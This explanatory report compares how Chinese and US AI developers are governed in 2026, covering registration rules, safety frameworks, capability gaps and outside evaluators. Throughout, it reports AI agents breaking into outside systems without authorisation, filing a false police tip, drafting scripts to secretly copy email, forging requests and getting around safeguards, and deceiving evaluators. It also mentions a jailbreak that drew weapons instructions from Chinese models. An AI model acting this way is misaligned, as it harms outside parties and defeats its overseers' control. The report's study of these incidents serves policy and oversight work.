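# Are Chinese AI developers better or worse governed than US labs, and what evidence could settle it?

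## What is being compared, and why it is hard to see

US and Chinese companies build most of the leading general-purpose AI models, and observers disagree about which country controls its developers better. In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their AI agents (models that use computer tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention) had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026), an analysis by China's state news agency, Xinhua, recounts all three cases. No Chinese developer is known to have made a comparable disclosure.

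The contrast has since blurred a little. By late September, Reuters journalists had reviewed more than 200 documents and found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. Then on 16 October Tencent acknowledged that agents it used to evaluate other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it did not intend. The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reported that this was apparently the first such admission by a major Chinese company, and that it came two days after outside researchers published the activity. The researchers did not claim a break-in. Some observers attribute the continued scarcity of Chinese reports to firm state control, others to concealment, and others to Chinese models not yet being capable enough to cause such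 incidents.

### The developers

This report compares nine Chinese companies with five American ones. Four of the Chinese companies are large technology groups: Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), Tencent (whose AI unit is Hunyuan), ByteDance (owner of TikTok) and the search company Baidu. The other five are younger firms whose main business is AI. DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, became famous in early 2025 with its R1 model. Moonshot, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019 under the name Zhipu, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange. MiniMax and StepFun are from Shanghai. The American companies are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok).

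China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power for AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The Chinese industry also extends well beyond nine companies. Bloomberg Intelligence counts nearly 1,000 large language models in the country, a figure cited by the columnist Catherine Thorbecke in The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*. Findings about Alibaba or DeepSeek may not apply to the many lesser-known developers.

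### Three layers of governance

A developer's governance is the set of constraints on what it trains, uses internally and releases. Those constraints come from three sources, and a company can be tightly constrained by one but only loosely by another.

State rules are the laws, regulations and official guidance that apply to a developer. China's best-known requirement is registration, which means that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, receives an assessment and a filing for each public-facing AI service before launch. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that contrasts a Chinese licensing regime for certain AI systems with an American approach built on prohibitions. Its own documents were collected in April 2024, so the description is only a starting point.

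Internal controls are the company's own arrangements for who may start a training run, how much network access an agent gets during a test, who watches the logs and who can stop a release. Outside scrutiny comes from independent testers, journalists, researchers, investors and employees willing to speak in public.

Tencent is a case where internal controls lagged behind state rules. In May 2026, the Chinese government issued guidance that AI agents should stay within authorised boundaries and that systems should block abnormal behaviour, according to The Straits Times. Between 28 September and 8 October, agents repeatedly tried to extract information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. The research group Swarmchasers linked the infrastructure the agents ran on to Tencent's cloud. Tencent later said it was strengthening its network access controls and its monitoring of agents, which suggests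 that neither had been adequate.

At OpenAI the mismatch is between scrutiny and control. Few companies have so many outsiders watching them, yet in July OpenAI failed to contain agents it was testing. Calling its internal controls weak would still be too simple. In September it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to the Associated Press chronology in Broadband Breakfast's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

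DeepSeek may show the reverse pattern, doing more safety work internally than outsiders can examine. Fangcun AI, a start-up with roots in Tsinghua University and one of few independent AI testers in China, evaluated a recent lightweight DeepSeek model and found it clearly safer than earlier ones, though some of its behaviour still worried the testers. Its chief executive, Xiaojian Li, concluded that DeepSeek puts much more effort into safety than before, "but they do not announce this", as AFP quoted him in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). Li's inference from the finished model's behaviour is reasonable, but he had not seen the company's procedures.

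Governance is also easily confused with its outcomes. The number of incidents a company has depends on its controls, but also on how many agents it runs, how capable they are, what they can access, and luck. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website, but the tip went to spam and never reached the police. If the spam filter had let it through, detectives might have spent a week on it, even though Anthropic's controls would have been the same.

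Differences in visibility also complicate the comparison, because a careful developer may disclose little and a careless one may disclose a lot. Developers can also have reasons for publishing that have little to do with safety. Xinhua quotes Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London as saying that OpenAI's warning about its unreleased model's hacking skills "conveniently serves as an ad for it". Chinese state media have an obvious interest in that reading, but it is still a fair reason not to count every disclosure in a developer's favor.

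### Open weights, documents and tests

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces. If a developer publishes them, the model has open weights and anyone can download, run and modify it. If the developer keeps them private, the model is closed and users can reach it only through an interface the developer controls. Most leading Chinese companies release their best models openly, while the leading American models are mostly closed. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Baidu, which had pursued a closed strategy, now publishes the weights of some of its flagship models.

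This difference affects how a developer can govern its models. The developer of a closed model can monitor use, ban users, patch a safeguard or withdraw the model. A developer that releases open weights permanently gives up most of those options, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Copies run on private machines, and their owners can remove the refusals that the developer trained in, so the developer has to apply its controls before release. Open weights also separate the developer from the operator. An agent running on a Qwen model may belong to a university in another country, and its misbehaviour is some evidence about the model but little about how Alibaba supervises its own agents. In the Tencent case, similarly, Tencent ran the agents but said that the activity did not originate from its own Hunyuan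 models.

Much of the debate concerns two kinds of company document. A safety framework sets out the safeguards a developer promises to have in place before it releases a model with a given level of dangerous capability. A system card, usually published when a model is released, reports the tests the developer ran on that model and the risks it found. Readers can use the card to check whether the company did what its framework promised for that model. At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, companies including Zhipu, now Z.ai, pledged to publish safety frameworks. Both kinds of document are more useful than a general assurance. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all said that they regularly test their systems and update their safeguards, but nobody can check these statements because they include no specific models or results.

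The most important results in a system card come from dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could materially help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, or could escape human control. Outsiders also run such tests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested this leading Chinese open model on a benchmark of 41 known browser vulnerabilities. The model has to build the most powerful working attack it can from each one. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks, against 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Z.ai had published no benchmark results on the model's cyber capability, agent security or safeguards, so the public record on those subjects came from a foreign government.

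### How far apart the models are

Capability matters to the comparison because more capable agents can do more damage when controls fail. Most estimates of the capability gap between US and Chinese models count the months between the release of a newer model and that of an older one with similar performance. The estimates differ because they compare different things.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the lag is 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Comparing open with closed models only roughly compares China with the United States, because OpenAI and Google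 have also released open models and Alibaba keeps some of its own closed. In practice, the two comparisons give similar results. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus at 149.1. But these scores are quite uncertain. The interval around Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159, which includes the central estimates for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In the summer of 2026, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months between open and closed models in hacking skill alone. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. In longer exercises, which require a model to move through a simulated corporate network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI regards the longer exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it warns against extending the result to other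 capabilities. It also declined to predict whether open models would match the large jumps in cyber capability that two closed models had made in April. Its internal tests in 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months.

The official Chinese estimate is the least documented. CAC officials told a foreign diplomat in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about three to six months behind leading US models, and the diplomat relayed this to Reuters anonymously. The estimate came without a method, so it is best read as evidence of what the regulator believes, or wants foreigners to believe.

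Other estimates are larger. In May, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and 80,000 Hours puts China's best models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train towards, and suggests that public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. However, its data may make open models look worse than they are, because outside companies that host them sometimes run them badly. Most of this evidence fits a lag of four to eight months in mid-2026.

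All the estimates with a stated method cover only models that outsiders can access. The American break-ins happened during the companies' own testing, and OpenAI already had GPT-6.1 Astra when it decided not to release it. No published figure compares the models that the two countries' developers run internally.

### What outsiders can observe

Opacity means that outsiders cannot observe a developer's practices, good or bad. They can see what the company publishes, the models it releases and the events that become public, but not its training runs, the AI agents it uses internally, tests with unpublished results, incidents that staff contained, or most of its communication with its regulator. Any claim about how well a developer is governed is therefore an inference from what outsiders can see to what they cannot, and each kind of visible evidence is a biased sample.

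Companies choose what to publish. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", which is already fragile abroad. American labs also have reputations to protect, but they face former employees who speak out and a press that follows them closely. Reuters found that Chinese companies had faced less of both. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and the CAC did not reply to its reporters' questions.

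Outsiders can examine many released Chinese models more freely than American ones, even though they know less about the companies that made them. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers without asking Z.ai, while it had to use cloud services to test the closed American models. But testing a model shows little about how its maker supervises the agents it uses internally. Li of Fangcun AI adds that advanced models can tell when someone is evaluating them and may change their answers.

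Incidents become public unevenly and often late. Outsiders found the Tencent agents because the agents were sending requests to another company's public service. Outsiders can also detect activity without being able to tell who is responsible. The research lab Transluce found apparent hacking attempts by AI agents against a Canadian government website but could not confidently link them to OpenAI, though they resembled activity it had earlier traced to the company. Anthropic's false police tip dates from 18 July but did not become public until 9 October.

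Some incidents leave no trace outside the company. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. DeepSeek said in September that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests and get around safeguards. Outsiders know of both cases only because the companies chose to describe them. If either had kept quiet, outsiders could not have told it apart from a company where nothing had happened.

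## The case that Chinese developers are better governed

People who consider Chinese developers better governed mostly argue from the laws those developers must follow. Outsiders can read these laws but see little of what happens inside the companies. A Chinese company must satisfy a regulator before it offers a chatbot to the public, while an American one mostly follows commitments it wrote for itself. The Chinese state can also order a product off the market.

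The scientific journal Nature gave this view prominence in late 2025 with an article whose key passage appears in Briefly's *China is leading the world on AI governance* (2025). In that passage, which is about diplomacy, Nature urged governments to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed to coordinate AI regulation. Twenty-nine countries, including Pakistan, Russia, Malaysia and Indonesia, have since signed up as founders, according to The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive*. But a country can lead in building international institutions and still supervise its own companies badly, so the article supports a narrower claim than its title suggests.

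A scientist quoted in Nature called DeepSeek "the most regulated" AI company in the world. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* quotes that description and disputes it. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that grades developers in its AI Safety Index, remarked in the December 2025 edition that Chinese rules give firms a stronger baseline on some indicators. That remark concerns only the minimum the law requires.

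The Chinese government describes its approach as a balance between development and security. In ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited continuing work on laws, policies, application norms and ethics rules. OhmyNews' Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* contrasts how the two countries organize governance. In China, it argues, the CAC directs a standards committee, whose frameworks feed into national standards, then industry rules and finally company practice. The United States has no single body in charge, and state laws and voluntary company policies fill the gap.

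### Registration, step by step

The central legal text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The measures are binding and cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. In practice, these services include general-purpose chatbots.

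The company first tests its service or hires an outside assessor to do so. It then submits the results to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and the rules its staff used to label training data. The provincial office reviews the application and passes it to the national regulator. Officials can also try out the model. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a similar process for AI assessment in general, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify and regulators carry out spot checks (*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, from the state radio website 央广网, 2026).

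The pass marks come from a technical standard that TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published in February 2024. A national standard built on the same approach replaced it in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of at least 300 questions drawn from a separate set that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of at least 300 drawn from a third set that it ought to answer. Without the 5% limit, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse almost everything. Reviewers also check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable.

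A list of 31 risks in five groups determines what counts as acceptable. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to subvert the state. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of individual rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medical advice. Registration is a real test, because a company has to meet numerical thresholds before launch. But the company writes the questions, and the test largely covers what a chatbot says.

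Regulators do enforce the registration requirement. In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign against AI misuse. Its first phase targeted unregistered models and failures in training-data management and content labelling, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of that year. The Shanghai office had 15 major platforms clean up unregistered AI products and the advertising for them. By June 2025, websites and AI platforms under its direction had removed more than 820,000 pieces of content, penalised more than 1,400 accounts and taken more than 2,700 non-compliant agents offline. The Shanghai office also summoned the operators of a companionship app, Zhumengdao, because its virtual characters had produced vulgar content.

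These cases support the claim that the Chinese state can stop a product, but they are weaker evidence of how it would handle a dangerous frontier model. Mondaq found that administrative penalties across the country mostly concerned content management and registration. None of its examples involved a company that had built a model with dangerous hacking skills or had lost track of an agent during a test.

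### Labels, ethics committees, companions and agents

Other Chinese rules cover more than the launch of a chatbot. Since 1 September 2025, online services have been legally required to put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The main Chinese AI platforms have announced how they comply, and more than 30 companies in a Shanghai alliance test whether they can read each other's hidden labels. Labelling helps people recognise synthetic images and text, but it does little to keep an agent within its permissions. California has passed similar laws.

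The ethics-review measures that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions issued on 2 April 2026 matter more for frontier development because they apply to research. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before the work begins, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), in the newsletter AI Safety in China. Its publisher, Concordia AI, is a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore. An earlier draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the ministries deleted that phrase. A company can send a review to an outside service centre, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts, but the same centre may not carry out both reviews.

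The August 2025 draft required this second review for projects including research on highly autonomous decision-making systems. That category could cover some of the agents that frontier developers build, depending on how officials interpret it. But in spring 2026 two state-backed institutes were still only planning the supporting standards on how to assess risk and what skills reviewers need. A committee inside a company can also become a formality if its members depend on the managers whose projects they review. These measures do not yet have an enforcement record comparable to that of the content rules.

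The rules on human-like services are also binding, and took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", such as AI companions, and exempt tutoring bots and productivity assistants. Providers may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors, and children under 14 need a parent's consent. When a user seems suicidal, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The final text was easier on the industry than the draft, which had required a human to take over the conversation in such an emergency. In July, before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents. That is good evidence that a Chinese regulator can make large developers give up a product feature.

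On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry published separate guidance on the use and development of AI agents, the kind of system involved in the American break-ins. Under the guidance, developers should improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over autonomous decisions, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The agencies also identify "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

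The Reuters article describes these provisions as requirements, but *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, written by lawyers and published on Mondaq, classifies the guidance as a policy document. Such a document sets out what regulators expect of companies and what later rules may contain, but it carries no penalties of its own. Tencent's agents strayed less than five months after the guidance was published.

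### Content first, catastrophe later

Critics argue that China's AI regulation, though extensive, focuses on the wrong risks. Researchers at the China Media Project, which publishes Lingua Sinica, tested this argument in late 2025. Using a simple, long-known technique, they got both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to provide instructions for making weapons and illegal drugs. The same technique no longer worked on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after a single attempt.

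The exercise was informal, and newer models may do better. Still, the researchers tested DeepSeek on the company's own website, the kind of public service that registration covers. If such a service can explain how to make a weapon, either the assessment does not test thoroughly for this problem or passing it does not guarantee much. Lingua Sinica also suspects that growth takes priority when it conflicts with safety. The State Council, China's cabinet, wants AI to reach 70% of society and the economy within two years, and provincial governments have often disregarded safety rules to meet central targets.

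In the registration standard's general provisions, TC260 tells providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for its use in making malware or biological or chemical weapons. But the measured part of the assessment has no pass mark for any of these risks. No Chinese law requires a developer to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or escape human control.

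State-backed testers have begun to fill this gap with voluntary tests. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark. But the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT also publishes its results without company names, so even if it ran every test, a customer or a foreign government could not tell from them which developer had failed.

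The most ambitious Chinese text on these risks is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, written under the CAC's guidance and released on 14 September 2026. The first version, from 2024, raised the possibility of future AI acquiring resources, replicating itself and seeking power. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) observed that the second version gave more weight to loss of control and the abuse of open models. The third version presents much of this as a current risk rather than a future one.

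TC260 now lists models that take system privileges without permission, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. Without naming a company, it refers to models that broke out of test environments and entered real outside systems to score better. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that humans may be unable to control the pace and direction of its development. According to OhmyNews, TC260's framework includes all the catastrophic risks raised in the American debate, along with concerns that American documents leave out, such as threats to ideological security. The committee also counts foreign export controls among the inherent safety risks of AI, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software.

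On paper, then, Chinese officials and American safety researchers worry about many of the same things. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told state television that the framework is not mandatory, but that regulators can use it as a standard when they supervise companies (interview reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). That gives companies some reason to follow it, particularly because Chinese regulators have wide discretion.

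It is still different from a duty that depends on capability, such as one requiring a developer to secure its model's weights and limit its agents' network access before continuing once the model reaches a certain level of hacking skill. TC260 recommends sorting risks into five grades by setting, level of intelligence and scale of use, but a company whose model moves up a grade takes on no new legal obligation. The committee also explicitly puts promoting innovation first among its priorities.

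Officials acknowledge some of the practical weaknesses. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state media that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails, 央广网 reported. The admission is significant because guardrails are the filters and trained refusals that keep a model from causing harm.

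### What falls outside registration

The most serious gap in registration is that Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model, run thousands of agents on it internally and test their hacking skills without registering anything until it prepares a public launch.

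The registration rules apply to public services, so they would not have applied if a Chinese developer had tested an unreleased model in the way that led to the American break-ins. Tencent's agents, which were evaluating other companies' models, were not a public service either. Other rules cover companies' internal work, but they are either new or not binding.

| Instrument | Legal force | Whom it covers | Covers purely internal work? |
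|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures and registration (2023) | Binding | Providers of public services in mainland China | No |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Binding | Online information services | No |
| Ethics-review measures (April 2026) | Binding | Universities, research institutes and companies | Yes, before a project starts |
| Guidance on agents (May 2026) | Policy document | Developers and users of agents | Possibly, as an expectation |
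| Rules on human-like services (July 2026) | Binding | Services offering continuous emotional interaction | No |
| Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Voluntary | Developers, providers and users | Yes, as advice |

General cybersecurity law still applies inside a company. It requires companies to report serious incidents, and a company whose agent broke into another firm's servers could not defend itself by saying it had never launched a product. But these laws take effect mainly after something has gone wrong. Registration is the part of the regime that makes developers prove something in advance, and it does not cover this internal activity.

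Weights released abroad fall outside registration for a similar reason. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, and a company that uploads a model's weights to a foreign website for foreign users is not providing such a service. This is an inference from the measures' scope, since they do not mention open weights. It matters less in practice because the large developers usually also offer a chatbot in China, which has to be registered. However, the assessment covers the chatbot with its filters and blocked keywords, which people who download the weights do not get.

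In the new framework, TC260 acknowledges that developers cannot maintain the safeguards on open models after release. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two legal scholars at Tongji University, argue in a paper summarised by AI Safety in China that the country also lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models and track their spread. They propose a permanent centre to do this, and would match controls to each model's capability. They see no urgent need to regulate open models for now, although a jump in capability could change that quickly.

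### How fast the state could close the gaps

Defenders of the Chinese system can reasonably reply that the CAC already has a register, a network of provincial offices and a body of technical standards, and that companies are used to submitting their models for inspection. If the CAC decided to assess models for weapons or loss-of-control risks, it could add questions and a pass mark to the existing assessment. The US government would first have to create much of this system.

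Recent events partly support them. When OpenClaw, a popular agent program, spread through China in early 2026, the industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. The national cybersecurity response team followed in mid-March and the Ministry of State Security a week later. By 8 May, China had national guidance on agents. Binding rules took slightly longer. The rules on human-like services were released in draft in December 2025 and took effect in July 2026, and the ethics-review measures took about eight months to go from draft to final text.

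Those intervals are similar to the lag of roughly four to eight months between Chinese and American models. A regulator in Beijing responding to an American incident might therefore have a binding rule ready around the time Chinese models can cause the same trouble. This advantage of coming second would depend on the regulator starting to draft at once, and on the models Chinese companies use internally not being much further ahead than the ones they release.

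There are signs that Chinese officials have started to address the risks from advanced AI. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, warned on 1 September about frontier models that get around test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China has also begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, believes would be the first such standard in the world. If it covered agents that companies use internally, it would address the largest gap in the current rules.

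In a July speech excerpted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), President Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under control. A foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation.

A general AI law nevertheless looks some way off. Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have proposed texts, and two of them now emphasise extreme risks. But the government has not committed to a date, and AI Safety in China reported that two articles in state media in April opposed a comprehensive law, one because conditions were "not ripe". They argued that a fixed statute would be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly.

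The argument from speed also has a weakness, because a state that can tighten its rules within months can relax them just as quickly. Chinese regulators softened the companion rules when the industry would have struggled to comply. The power to act quickly is a reason to expect good governance only if the government is willing to use it against its own leading companies. It has shown that it will do so over content, registration and the protection of children, but it has not yet faced a public test over a dangerous capability in a model that China needs to compete with the United States.

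## The case that US labs are better governed

Defenders of the American labs base their case on internal controls and outside scrutiny, the two layers of governance other than law. They can concede much of the argument about Chinese law, since no American regulator inspects a chatbot before launch and federal law requires little of a company that wants to release a powerful model. But they argue that the leading American companies have put in writing which capabilities would be too dangerous to release without extra safeguards, and that these companies test for those capabilities, report what they find and let outside researchers check part of the work.

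Employees, journalists, legislators or the courts can contradict a company that misleads the public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that families have sued OpenAI and Google, claiming that chatbots encouraged relatives to kill themselves. Plaintiffs in American courts can demand internal documents, so they can use a lawsuit to scrutinize a company as well as to seek damages.

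### From threshold to release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, including High and, above it, Critical. Under the definition in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks from them without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

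In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached that conclusion only the night before. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already begun moving work on its stronger models into isolated test environments with less network access and more monitoring.

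In further tests, Astra earned a perfect score on a benchmark of attacks on known flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a private test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra Critical.

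The designation required OpenAI to guard against malicious users and against the model acting on its own. To counter malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more firmly. In tests that tried to talk the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. To guard against the model acting on its own, OpenAI added monitors that check its reasoning and actions and halt anything that looks unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted the company's warning that these monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

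OpenAI then judged that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. It withheld the most advanced cyber functions from ordinary users. A small group of testers got access first, and more security defenders were to follow. Outsiders can compare each of these steps with the published framework, whereas China's registration procedure has no equivalent.

One objection is that OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and graded the results itself. In its announcement, it did not give a minimum refusal rate for release. About one in twelve hostile requests still got through that layer, and OpenAI alone decided whether the remaining layers made up for this. The Future of Life Institute adds that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such decisions. The institute could not establish who at Google DeepMind, apart from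 senior executives, can halt a deployment.

The argument is also weaker for Meta and xAI than for the other three companies. Meta has published a fuller framework but has no mechanism for auditing it. xAI has written thresholds, but the institute found no procedure linking a breach to a release decision and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

### Pauses, and promises to pause

OpenAI tightened several controls only after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI increased its monitoring, because it had not learned of the break-in until a week later, and isolated its test environments more thoroughly. On 18 August OpenAI said it was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

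OpenAI says in its own account that it believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company was running internal tests without protections that it already applied to customers' use of its models.

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, then resumed smaller work under stricter controls. It delayed a large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, until 28 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company attributed this caution to the incident and the early results on Astra. In September, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns.

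These delays are evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the company gave up time in a close commercial race without a regulator ordering it to. They are weaker evidence of what it would do next time, since its managers decided both when to stop and when the new safeguards were good enough to start again.

Binding promises would help here, but the companies have been withdrawing theirs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their pledges too, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

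Anthropic and OpenAI have both since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. The usual defence of this condition, which has some merit, is that a careful company that stops alone hands the lead to a careless one. But a pledge with this condition lapses in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

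### Outside evaluators

OpenAI says it has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Before GPT-5 came out, outsiders examined its ability to work autonomously, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. Britain's AISI also tests American models, some before release.

Testing only the finished model misses serious risks. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which does such tests, points out that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Apollo says no test of a final version could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

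METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could escape human control, has had more access to the companies than most outside groups. METR says that when it reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it received unpublished documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a later, broader exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write out as they work. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report.

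In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring outside evaluators into the company on a more lasting basis, with employee-like access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to do the same. Anthropic started first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. The team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block what they publish. It can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may tell readers when it disagrees with a redaction.

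Not every evaluator gets these terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that conducts narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with significant other business with a lab should be its embedded evaluator, which seems right.

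OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

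Apollo's terms support his point, though they are better than nothing. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence behind a finding, but may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which at least shows readers where information is missing.

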